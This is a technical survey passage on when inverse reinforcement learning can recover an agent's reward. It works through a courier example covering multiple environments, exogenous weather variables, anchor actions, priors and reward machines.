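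Let $D$ and $\tilde D$ be the value of the shop minus the value of home in the first and second environments. By Cao and colleagues' formula, the reward for staying at the shop exceeds the reward for staying at home by $0.890 + 0.1D$ according to the first record and by $0.844 + 0.1\tilde D$ according to the second. At home, the reward for moving exceeds the reward for staying by $0.890 - 0.81D$ and $0.844 - 0.54\tilde D$, respectively. Both environments have the same rewards, so the two expressions for each difference must be equal, and the only solution is $D = 1.10$ and $\tilde D = 1.56$. With these values, moving earns the same reward as staying, and being at the shop earns 1 more than being at home, which is the true reward.

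This works in theory but would make a poor experiment, because her probability of leaving home differs between the environments by only about one percentage point. An observer would need close to 18,000 decisions in each environment even to detect that difference at two standard errors. An observer who recorded 71 per cent in both environments would calculate $D = 0$, infer the logarithmic reward, and conclude that she doesn't care where she is.

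Closing the road is far more informative because moving and staying then have the same consequences, so her log-odds directly give the difference between their rewards. An error of one percentage point in the second policy now shifts $D$ by about 0.05 instead of about 1.1. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, the stability of the result depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how much a small error in the data changes the solution.

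Their Theorem 2 covers any two environments. The reward is identifiable if the pair is "value-distinguishing", which means that no change to the two value functions can leave both policies intact unless at least one of the changes is a constant. Rolland and colleagues object that this is difficult to check, and turn it into a computation. Let $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ be the tables of next-state probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments, and $I$ the identity matrix. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

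$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations that behaviour supplies. There are $2n$ unknown values, $n$ per environment, and the added constant always remains free, so the rank is at most $2n-1$.

Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on randomly generated dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was the required 35 for all 100 random seeds. They also tested a 100-square grid on which the agent moves up, down, left or right, but sometimes lands on a random neighbouring square instead. Two versions of the grid, one with random moves 40 per cent of the time and the other with 20 per cent, were enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

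Random dynamics are an easy test, because a random table is unlikely to contain the regularities that make equations redundant. Still, the 18-state result shows how much extra information a second environment can provide. There are 90 equations, one per state and action, and only 35 of them are independent. The observer can use the other 55 to check whether the two agents share a reward, since the equations will usually have no solution if the rewards differ.

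The rank is also unreliable when the observer has only estimated the dynamics, because a tiny error can make redundant equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a guarantee only when the matrix's second smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another independent equation, exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor. Here $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each table of probabilities. For the courier with success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the singular value is about 0.026, so the guarantee holds only if the observer knows the success rates to within about 0.7 percentage points. If the road is closed in the second environment, accuracy to within 2.6 points is enough.

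### Different discount factors

Two agents in the same world also suffice if they share a reward but discount the future differently. Cao and colleagues show this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted a reward to the policy of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random points. Each time, the reward fit the policy almost perfectly but was wrong. When they added the policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.25, the same procedure consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

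The impatient agent helps because it acts mostly on immediate payoffs, while the patient agent's policy mixes them with future ones. The agents' actions must differ enough in where they lead. Rolland and colleagues check this with a rank test, which requires the differences between the actions' probability tables to give $n-1$ independent equations. Their 100-square grid passes this test too.

Outside a simulation, different discount factors are harder to use than different environments. An observer can see that a road has closed, but using discount factors requires knowing how patient each agent is and assuming that patient and impatient agents want the same things. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent while its environment changes over time, which avoids comparing different agents. This requires the agent to keep the same reward and adapt its behaviour to each change.

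### Continuous worlds

These results cover finite sets of states and actions, but the ambiguity is the same in a continuous world. Cao and colleagues work through a version of Kalman's 1964 problem, with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. Even when the observer knows the reward is quadratic, observing one policy leaves two coefficients undetermined, besides the constant. Observing a policy for each of two known discount factors always determines those two coefficients.

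*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to a broad class of continuous state and action spaces, for tasks with a fixed end. It also shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error of the estimate falls in proportion to one over the number of recorded trajectories. However, this measure counts an error in the feature weights more when it makes the fit deteriorate more sharply. Errors that have no effect on behaviour don't count at all, so the guarantee does not limit them, however many trajectories are recorded.

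### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer with a single policy can still identify the reward by assuming that it depends on the state but not the action. This rules out most of the shaped rewards in the table, because they assign different amounts to staying and moving. For the courier without weather, her preference for moving from home must then come entirely from the value of the shop. Her log-odds of 0.89 equal $0.81D$, so $D = 1.10$ and the shop is again worth 1 more than home.

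Observed behaviour can refute the assumption. Suppose she leaves home 71 per cent of the time but stays at the shop only 60 per cent of the time. The first figure requires $D = 1.10$ and the second requires $D = 0.50$, so no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for such a reward to exist.

Even when a reward function explains an agent's behaviour, it may not be the only one that does. A knight on a chessboard, for example, always alternates between dark and light squares. If the discount factor is 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every dark square and subtracting 1 from every light one doesn't change which routes are best. A knight starting on a dark square gains 0.9, then loses 1 on its next move, which is discounted to 0.9. Later gains and losses cancel in the same way whichever route the knight takes, so no record of its moves could reveal the change.

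Cao and colleagues prove that when each action has only one possible outcome, problems of this type are the only obstacle. Two states count as linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from some common state. The reward is identifiable exactly when chains of links connect all the states. On the chessboard, links join only squares of the same color. If the knight could also stand still, every square would be linked to the squares one move away, and the ambiguity would disappear. When outcomes are uncertain, the same result holds if each state offers at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states. The theorem clarifies a condition that Fu and colleagues used in 2018 for learning transferable rewards. Cao and colleagues say the earlier condition was too weak on some readings because it did not specify what the actions must be able to do.

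A known end date can also help identify the reward, even if the reward doesn't depend only on states. Kim and colleagues (2021) showed this for worlds where each action has only one possible outcome, and Cao and colleagues extended it to worlds where outcomes are uncertain. As the end approaches, fewer steps remain, so the agent's policy changes although its reward does not. Suppose the courier has a last working day after which nothing counts. At her final decision she stays or moves with equal probability, which shows that neither action is more rewarding in itself. One decision earlier, she leaves home with probability 0.69. Her log-odds are then 0.81, so being at the shop for one step is worth 1. The observer needs many records of complete runs, must know what the agent receives at the end, and must be right that the reward doesn't change over time.

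### Environments chosen by the observer

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much an observer can learn about an agent's reward by choosing the environments it acts in. For example, a psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, and a car maker can ask a driver to try another road. They assume the agent optimises perfectly and its reward depends only on the state.

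A perfect optimiser's goals are harder to infer than a soft-optimal agent's, because its choices show only which action is best, while a soft-optimal agent's log-odds measure how strongly it prefers one action to another. Tripling all of a perfect optimiser's rewards doesn't change its behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, because every action is then optimal. Amin and Singh call such ambiguities "representational" and regard them as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They call an ambiguity "experimental" if two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere the observer has not yet looked. They count adding a constant to every reward as representational, which is right as long as the set of states is fixed. If the courier can resign, however, the constant can change its behaviour.

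If the observer can impose any dynamics at all, a short procedure removes the experimental ambiguity:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other takes it to its partner. The agent's choices show which state of each pair it prefers. Repeat with the winners until one state, the best, remains.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there for ever and a gamble between the best and the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. The odds give the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

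Each experiment tests many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough.

Experimenters cannot create every environment (a psychologist cannot make a mouse jump from one corner of a maze to another), so Amin and Singh also study an observer with a limited choice of environments. At each round, their algorithm chooses the environment expected to rule out the largest share of the remaining possible rewards if the agent responds in the least informative way. They prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

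They tested it with simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, in which the observer placed the walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. From a single maze, even the best of many settings left an error above 5 on the worst-estimated square. After 25 mazes chosen by the algorithm, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The algorithm had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. Random mazes seemed to stop yielding new information, since most give the agent much the same choices.

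### Ambiguities that do no harm

An observer who only wants to predict an agent's behaviour in one new environment may not need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues cite Skalse and colleagues (2022) among those who have studied which changes to a reward preserve optimal policies, and add a test for when the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the observer has seen the agent in two environments and wants to predict its behaviour in a third. Every reward that fits the first two gives the right policy in the third if and only if watching the agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. The test is again a comparison of ranks, so the observer can run it before the agent enters the third environment.

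Rolland and colleagues prove that observing an agent under two discount factors, or levels of patience, is enough to predict its behaviour under any third if one of its actions commutes with all the others. Two actions commute if their order doesn't affect where the agent is likely to end up. The courier's actions commute even with the weather included, since staying and then moving gives her the same chance of reaching each place as moving and then staying. An observer who has seen her under two discount factors can therefore predict her behaviour under any other, although the weather prevents the observer from identifying her reward. A reward that gives these predictions correctly might still give wrong ones if the weather became wetter.

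In a game, the other player is part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds soft-optimally. For example, rangers set a patrol schedule and poachers react to it. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward well enough to choose a good strategy.

Suppose the rangers patrol north and south equally often, and the poachers also split their time equally. The poachers may be indifferent to patrols, or they may gain 1 where there is no patrol and lose 1 where there is a patrol. Under this even schedule, poachers who care about patrols average zero in both places, so they would behave the same way as indifferent ones however long we watched. If the rangers go north 80 per cent of the time, poachers who care about patrols choose the south 77 per cent of the time, while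 indifferent ones still choose it half the time.

Changing the schedule once settles this case because there are only two explanations. In general, a follower with two actions reveals only one number per schedule, so any single schedule leaves at least one combination of two unknown weights undetermined. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no fixed strategy by the leader is informative enough. In these games, even with unlimited observations, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss will fall below a certain positive level.

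They address this by choosing strategies that test the follower, as Amin and Singh choose mazes. With their algorithm, the leader's loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of interactions, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games. To get this information, the rangers have to run some patrols that they would not otherwise have chosen.

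## What does a factored model reveal about the goal, and what does it hide?

Two environments were enough without weather to determine the courier's reward up to a constant, but no number of environments is enough once weather is included. This follows from Corollary 6 of Rolland and colleagues, which applies to any exogenous variable, even one that behaves differently in each environment and influences everything else. For example, the result would still hold if rain made the courier's moves fail more often.

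An observer who knows the dependency graph can therefore list, before collecting any data, some of the preferences that behaviour will never show.

### Why a taste for dry weather leaves no trace

Suppose the courier gets an extra reward of 1 for every dry step, wherever she is and whatever she does. If 70 per cent of steps are dry, the expected discounted total of these bonuses is 7.3 when the current step is dry and 6.3 when it is wet. Staying or moving doesn't affect the weather, so the bonus adds the same amount to the value of each. Her choices depend only on the difference between those values, so the bonus doesn't change them.

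In an environment where half of all steps are dry, the bonuses are worth 5.5 on a dry day and 4.5 on a wet one, but they still cancel. They would also cancel if the bonus were 1,000, or if it were −1,000, meaning that she hated dry weather.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let $e$ be an exogenous variable and $f(e)$ any reward that depends on $e$ alone. In each environment, define

$$X(e) = f(e) + \gamma \sum_{e'} P(e' \mid e)\, X(e').$$

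This equation always has exactly one solution, because the discount factor is below 1. Adding $X(e)$ to the value function in Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy gives the old reward plus $f(e)$, with the policy unchanged. Although $X$ differs between environments, $f$ is the same in all of them, so no combination of records can rule $f$ out. If the exogenous variable takes $k$ values, there are $k$ independent rewards of this kind, including the familiar constant.

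The same fact allows a planner to ignore the weather. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) proves that when a reward is the sum of two parts, one of which depends only on exogenous variables, every policy that is optimal for the other part is optimal for the whole problem. This is also why an observer can't recover the exogenous part of the reward.

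### The courier in three environments

The observer can never infer the weather-only reward, but other ambiguities disappear as the observer sees more environments. Suppose the observer records the courier's exact policy in three environments. In the first, the chance of dry weather is 0.7 and the chance that a move succeeds is 0.9. These chances are 0.5 and 0.6 in the second environment, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the third.

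After the first environment, four independent changes to the reward remain invisible, one for each state:

- a constant added to every reward;
- a bonus for every dry step, wherever she is;
- the potential shaping of the shop, calculated for a success rate of 0.9;
- a gamble at the shop, which pays 3 on each dry step she begins there and costs 7 on each wet one.

Her behavior doesn't reveal the gamble because she chooses where to go before she knows the next step's weather, and the gamble's average reward is $0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 7 = 0$. She has no reason to seek or avoid it.

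In the second environment, the gamble loses 2 per step on average, which lowers the shop's reward from its true value of 1 to −1. A courier with this reward would leave home only 30 per cent of the time, but the real one leaves 70 per cent of the time, so the observer can rule out adding the gamble alone. The observer can also rule out adding only a potential of 40 at the shop, which predicts 93 per cent. But the two errors are equal and opposite in log-odds, so a reward that contains both fits the first two records perfectly. This combination, the constant and the dry-weather bonus are the three changes that the observer still cannot detect.

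The third environment breaks the combination. The gamble now loses 5 per step on average, and the potential no longer makes up for it.

| Chance of dry weather | Chance a move succeeds | Leaves home: true reward | with gamble | with gamble and potential of 40 | with any dry-weather bonus | Invisible changes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3 |
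| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 2 |

Two invisible changes remain, the constant and the dry-weather bonus. By Corollary 6, adding more environments will not remove them. The first two environments give a rank of 5 where the rank condition requires 7 for identification, and all three give 10 where it requires 11.

Both chances have to vary for the count to go past 3. If only the weather changes, the success rate is still 0.9, the value used to calculate the potential. If only the success rate changes, the gamble still averages zero.

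### When an incomplete reward is good enough

The last two ambiguities make no difference to what the courier does in any world where she can't influence the weather. An observer who only wants to predict her behaviour in such worlds can stop after the third environment. Theorem 11 of Rolland and colleagues gives the exact form of their test for when the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Let $A_{12}$ be the matrix in the rank condition for the first two environments, and let $A_{123}$ be the larger matrix that also includes the third. With $n$ states, the ambiguity left by the first two records is harmless in the third environment if and only if

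$$\operatorname{rank}(A_{12}) = \operatorname{rank}(A_{123}) - n.$$

Two environments have $2n$ unknown values, of which $2n - \operatorname{rank}(A_{12})$ remain free. With three environments, $3n - \operatorname{rank}(A_{123})$ remain free. The condition requires these two numbers to be equal, meaning a third record would not rule out anything more.

That is enough because any reward that fits the first two records differs from the true reward by a change that is a potential shaping in both environments. If the third record would rule out none of these rewards, every such change is also a shaping in the third environment, so it doesn't affect the policy there. If the third record would rule some out, at least one such change is not a shaping in the third environment, and a reward that includes it gives the wrong policy there.

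For the courier's first two environments, the left side is 5 and the right side is $10 - 4 = 6$, so the condition fails. Predictions can then be badly wrong. For example, the gamble combined with the potential predicts that she leaves home 4 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 71 per cent. With all three environments, though, predictions carry over to any chance of dry weather and any success rate. They also carry over to worlds where wet days follow wet days or where rain slows her down, because a weather-only reward doesn't affect her behaviour there either.

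Rolland and colleagues tested this in WindyGridworld, a windy grid of 100 squares. At each step the agent moves, and the wind pushes it one more square. The wind blows in one of four directions, drawn anew at each step. A state combines a square and a wind direction, so there are 400 states. They observed agents that shared a reward but faced different distributions of wind direction.

Each additional agent up to the fourth narrowed down the reward, and further agents added nothing. The reward recovered from four agents was visibly wrong. Yet for a mixture of winds that none of the four had faced, it produced the same policy as the true reward.

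They conjecture that the number four comes from the number of wind directions. The courier's gamble suggests why at least four mixtures are necessary. A gamble on the wind at one square assigns a payoff to each of the four directions, and it can't be detected if the payoffs average zero under every mixture observed. Three mixtures give only three equations for four payoffs, so some gamble always goes undetected. A fourth mixture generally rules it out. The courier faces only two kinds of weather, so two different chances of dry weather are enough to expose such a gamble.

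Two agents in the same windy world were enough to predict behaviour under a new discount factor. The actions there don't quite commute, because of the edges of the grid, so commuting actions are sufficient for this kind of prediction but not necessary. Some condition is still needed, because Rolland and colleagues also give an example with three states and two actions in which behaviour under two discount factors does not determine behaviour under a third.

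### The investing firm

The second test is a standard model from corporate finance. A firm decides at each step how much to invest. Its capital at the next step is whatever remains after depreciation plus the new investment. Its productivity is exogenous, meaning that it drifts up and down regardless of what the firm does. Rolland and colleagues divided capital and productivity into 20 levels each, which gives 400 states, and allowed 20 levels of investment. They observed the firm in two environments that differed only in the standard deviation of the random shocks to productivity, which was 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other.

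Identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552, so 248 of the 800 unknown values remain free. Corollary 6 explains 20 of these, one for each level of productivity. Others remain free because the two environments are too similar. Capital follows the same rule in both, so a potential attached to capital stays hidden, just as the shop's potential does when the courier's success rate never changes.

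Despite this ambiguity, the condition of Theorem 11 held for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6, fifteen times the larger of the two observed values. An economist could predict how the firm would invest in a far more volatile economy without being able to tell what its owners want.

The owners' reward can become identifiable if the observer knows its form. Theorem 7 covers rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features, none of which is a combination of the others. The observer adds the features to the matrix as columns, and adds rows that require the reward to be a weighted sum of them. If some combination of the features equals a constant, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2n + d - 1$. If no combination does, the reward is identifiable, including the constant, if the rank is $2n + d$.

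In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of three features. The firm's output and the capital it has left after depreciation each have a weight of 1, and the amount it invests has a weight of −1 because investment costs money. With these features known, the rank is 803 ($2 \times 400 + 3$), and Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward exactly. An accountant could supply the features, since output appears in the firm's income statement and capital on its balance sheet.

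The improvement comes entirely from the assumption about features. A reward for productivity alone is not a combination of output, capital and investment, so the observer has ruled it out without measuring it. If the owners valued high productivity for its own sake, the data would look the same and the method would still return weights of 1, 1 and −1.

Suppose the observer knows that the courier cares only about being at the shop and about not travelling in the wet. The observer can then identify both weights from a single environment. Her log-odds of leaving home are lower on wet days than on dry ones, and the difference is exactly the weight of her dislike of travelling in the wet. But if the observer adds a third feature, equal to 1 on every dry step, no record from any environment where the weather is exogenous will provide any information about its weight.

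### Reading preferences off the graph

An observer can find which preferences could show in behaviour by starting from the action in the dependency graph and following the arrows forward. For the courier, the arrows lead only to her location. If a part of the reward depends only on variables that the arrows don't reach, the observer cannot infer that part from behaviour.

Osband and Van Roy's definition of factored rewards suits this test. Their reward is a sum of terms, each with its own scope, like the factors of the dynamics. In their setting the agent receives each term separately as it acts, so it knows how much of its reward came from the weather. An observer who sees only behaviour can use the scopes to sort the terms. Behaviour can't reveal a term that depends on weather alone, but it may reveal one that depends on both weather and place.

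Combinations like this carry most of what an observer can learn about attitudes to the weather. Consider three couriers:

| Effect of a wet step on reward | At home | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes rain everywhere | −2 | −5 |
| Minds rain only at the shop | 0 | −3 |
| Enjoys rain, less so at the shop | +5 | +2 |

If their rewards are otherwise equal, all three behave identically in every environment where the weather is exogenous. With enough variety in the environments, the observer can learn that rain lowers the shop's reward by 3 relative to home, but can't learn whether the courier likes rain.

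The number of hidden rewards grows quickly with the number of exogenous variables. Ten on-or-off variables have 1,024 joint settings, and the reward can contain a separate invisible amount for each setting. The variables may also influence one another. If the season affects the weather and the courier affects neither, season and weather together act like one exogenous variable with more values.

Whether a variable is exogenous depends on what the agent can do. In the office described by Boutilier and colleagues, the laboratory has five degrees of tidiness. It becomes messier at random, and the robot can make it one degree tidier with each tidying action. A robot that values tidiness will therefore spend time in the lab when it could be fetching coffee. Without the tidying action, tidiness would be exogenous, because it would depend only on its own past. The robot might still value a tidy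 lab, but its behavior would not show it.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) reach the same boundary while asking a different question, namely how far a system's behaviour is evidence that it pursues a given goal. Their score is the amount by which the best-fitting soft-optimal agent with that goal predicts the behaviour better than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse chooses between two directions, one of which leads to cheese. It scores 0.19 if it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it always does. The score is zero for any goal that depends only on things the system's decisions can't affect (Proposition 3.3).

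They present this as a property that any good measure of goal-directedness should have. It seems right for what the courier is doing, since nobody would say she is pursuing dry weather. But she may still have a preference about the weather. MacDermott and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

Under their Theorem 4.1, if certain intermediate variables block every path between an agent's decisions and some final target, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, the courier may go to the shop only because customers collect their parcels there. If she affects the parcels only through her location, an observer can explain her choices at least as well by supposing that she simply wants to be at the shop.

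The two explanations predict different behavior when the graph changes. If she could send the parcels by drone, a courier who cares about parcels might stay at home, while one who cares about being at the shop would still go. So the graph also shows where an observer could easily mistake a means for an end.

### When someone gains control of the weather

All the reassuring results about prediction assume that exogenous variables stay exogenous. Corollary 6 implies that the hidden part of the reward begins to matter as soon as someone can control such a variable, though Rolland and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

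Suppose the city builds a roof over its streets, and an automated assistant acting for the courier can permanently close or open it. Two learned rewards fit every record of her behaviour, but one adds 1 for each dry step and the other subtracts 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent dry weather is worth 10 more than permanent rain under the first reward and 10 less under the second. If the courier likes dry weather but the assistant has learned the second reward, it opens the roof and she loses 10, which is as much as she could gain by spending her whole life at the shop.

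Setting the unknown bonus to zero, as a cautious learner might, is also a guess. The assistant would then leave the courier in the rain forever to save any expense, however small. Shah and colleagues describe this problem, in which an agent is indifferent to whatever its reward leaves out. Here the omission is hard to avoid because her past behaviour contains no information about the bonus.

The remedy is to watch the courier where she has some control over the weather she faces, such as when she can choose between a wet town and a dry one. In theory a little control is enough, but in practice it often isn't. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0. In the first environment, the agent's actions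 don't affect the state. In the second, one action in the zero-reward state slightly raises the chance of staying there. The rank condition holds however small this effect is, so unlimited data would identify the reward.

With finite data, an observer could infer the opposite of the true reward. If the effect is one percentage point, an agent with the true reward takes the harmful action about 49.8 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward about 50.2 per cent. An observer needs roughly 50,000 decisions in that state to tell the two agents apart at two standard errors. In a third environment, where actions strongly affect the state, an agent that acts on the opposite reward loses about 4.8 in total reward, nearly as much as five steps in the good state provide.

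Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles. In each environment, the reward changes that behavior doesn't reveal form a subspace of the space of all rewards, and the principal angles measure how close two of these subspaces come to overlapping. Large angles guarantee that a reward learned from limited data will transfer to any new dynamics. If a variable is exogenous in both environments, the two subspaces share more than constant changes to the reward, whichever environments are chosen.

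Choosing environments well doesn't remove this limit either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner pick environments from a fixed list. The learner first goes through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment where a demonstration would add the most information. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

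They guarantee that for environments on the list, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, however long the list is. Outside the list, the same rate holds only up to a bias that more data cannot reduce. If the weather is exogenous in every environment on the list, the learner can't estimate the courier's liking for dry weather, and the resulting bias could be large in an environment with a movable roof.

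## Can assumptions about the reward settle what behaviour cannot?

A Bayesian observer's odds between two rewards change only if the observed actions are more probable under one than the other. If both rewards predict the same behaviour, the odds stay where they started, however many decisions the observer sees.

Suppose the observer begins with an 80 per cent belief that the courier gains 1 from every dry step and a 20 per cent belief that she loses 1, whatever else she wants. No record from a world with exogenous weather will change these probabilities. If her assistant controls the roof over the city and acts on this belief, permanent dry weather has an expected advantage of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ over permanent rain, so the assistant closes the roof. If the observer had started at 40 per cent, the advantage would have been −2, and the assistant would have opened the roof.

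The belief can change if the prior links the weather to something behaviour does reveal. Say the observer thinks half of all couriers value the shop at 1 and half at 3, and that 90 per cent of the first group like dry weather but only 30 per cent of the second. The observer starts out 60 per cent confident that this courier likes dry weather, and becomes 90 per cent confident on learning that she values the shop at 1. But the 90 per cent figure comes from the prior, so watching her for longer can't correct it.

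An observer with no strong views who tries to treat all rewards alike still favours some answers over others. In the courier example with two places and no weather, suppose the observer knows her exact policy and gives each of her four rewards the same bell-curve prior, centred on zero. The most probable set of rewards that fits her policy is then the one with the smallest sum of squares, however wide the bell curve. It assigns −0.47 to staying at home, 0.03 to moving from home, 0.47 to staying at the shop and −0.03 to moving from the shop. This explains her policy partly by a liking for the move itself and partly by the value of the shop. If the road closes, it predicts that she will choose to move from home 62 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 50 per cent.

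With a Laplace prior, which favours zeros, the observer infers a reward of −0.47, 0, 0.47 and 0, and also predicts 62 per cent. The true reward (0, 0, 1 and 1) has as many zeros, but the observer does not infer it because the prior also penalises large values. To do better, the observer needs an assumption that is true of this courier in particular.

### Anchor actions

Behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. Economists usually fix that number by assuming that the reward of one action, called the anchor action, is known in every state. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller (1993) and Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) with showing how to calculate the other rewards from the anchor action's reward.

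For an anchor action $a_s$ in state $s$, the soft-optimal rule becomes an equation in which only the values are unknown:

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_s)\, V(s').$$

There is one such equation per state, and together they determine $V$. The log-odds of the other actions then give their $Q$ values, and subtracting the discounted future value from each $Q$ gives the reward. The anchor also reduces computation, because with it Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator solves only one linear system in total.

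Suppose the observer knows that the courier's reward for staying is 0 at home and 1 at the shop. Staying always works, so the value of each place is ten times the difference between the reward for staying there and the logarithm of the probability of staying. The values are 12.34 at home and 13.44 at the shop, and they give the correct rewards for moving, 0 at home and 1 at the shop. But the observer had already assumed most of the answer, which is the shop's advantage over home. The observer learned from behaviour only that moving has no reward or penalty of its own. If the model includes weather, the observer must also assume the reward for staying on dry and on wet days, and therefore how much the courier likes dry weather.

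Observers rarely know such numbers, so they often set the anchor's reward to zero everywhere. For the courier, the inferred reward for moving is then 8.10 at home and −8.10 at the shop. This reward reproduces her policy exactly, but it implies that she doesn't care where she is and likes moving from home as much as she dislikes moving from the shop. If the road closes, it predicts that she chooses to move from home more than 99.9 per cent of the time, when she would actually do so 50 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

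A single environment can't reveal a wrong anchor, because an anchor leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as the policy has free values, so every anchor fits every policy. The assumption that rewards depend only on the state is safer in this respect, since some policies contradict it. A second environment can reveal a wrong anchor. When moves succeed 60 per cent of the time, the zero anchor predicts that the courier leaves home 78 per cent of the time, but she leaves 70 per cent. Fewer than 200 decisions at home would usually be enough to show the difference.

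An anchor is easier to defend when it ends the task. If the courier can resign for a payoff the observer knows, the value of each state is that payoff minus the logarithm of her probability of resigning there. The observer can even detect her liking for dry weather if resigning ends the rewards she gets from the weather, because resigning then gives her some control over those rewards.

### Rewards with little variety

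The problem grows when the reward can change over time. A grid with 25 squares, five actions and 50 time steps has 6,250 reward values, and a complete record of the agent's policy leaves 1,250 numbers undetermined, one for each square at each step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) examines two assumptions that reduce how many are left undetermined.

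The first assumption is that the reward changes rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the last time step. It finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain, records a switch where that stretch begins, and repeats the search from there. To find where each stretch begins, it repeatedly halves the range of possible starting points instead of testing every one.

Shehab and colleagues tested this on ten random rewards, each with five switches. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five every time. Given recorded trajectories instead, it needed eight million to do as well. With one million it found 3.5 switches on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. It never found more switches than there were, so when data are scarce, the assumption makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

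Their second assumption is that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features. Unlike in the investing-firm example, the observer doesn't know the features in advance. If the rewards for each time step are the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so the method minimises the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which is much easier and usually has a similar effect.

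In the test, the values an agent placed on two squares, home and water, drifted over time. The learner inferred the reward on an open grid, and the researchers then used that reward to predict behaviour in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. The scores are log-likelihoods of trajectories from an agent with the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

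| Source of the predictions | Barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Reward with randomly drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Reward fixed over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Policy copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

With barriers, both competing rewards predicted behaviour worse than copying the old policy. Assuming few features worked almost as well as knowing the true reward, but the true reward had exactly two features, so the test doesn't show what happens when the assumption is wrong. Even with the assumption correct, the learner couldn't tell "home" and "water" from other pairs of features that combine to give the same rewards, such as their sum and difference. The researchers used the true features to line up the learned ones before comparing the two.

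### Tasks with stages

An agent's reward can also seem to change because the task has stages. A courier who collects parcels at a depot and takes them to a shop may pass the same street corner twice, heading for the depot the first time and the shop the second. No reward that depends only on her location can explain this. One remedy is to assume a mixture of subgoals, in which each stretch of behaviour aims at one simple target. The learner must then infer the targets and match each stretch to one of them. In 2011, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues took a related approach, sorting whole demonstrations into groups and inferring a reward for each group. A mixture can represent the courier's two targets, but not the requirement that she go to the depot first.

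A reward machine adds the order. It is a diagram of the task whose nodes record the agent's progress and whose arrows show which events move it from one node to another. The courier's machine would have one node for being empty-handed and one for carrying a parcel. Reaching the depot moves her from the first to the second, and reaching the shop with a parcel earns the reward and moves her back. Her location and node together form an ordinary Markov state, so standard IRL applies again once the learner knows the machine.

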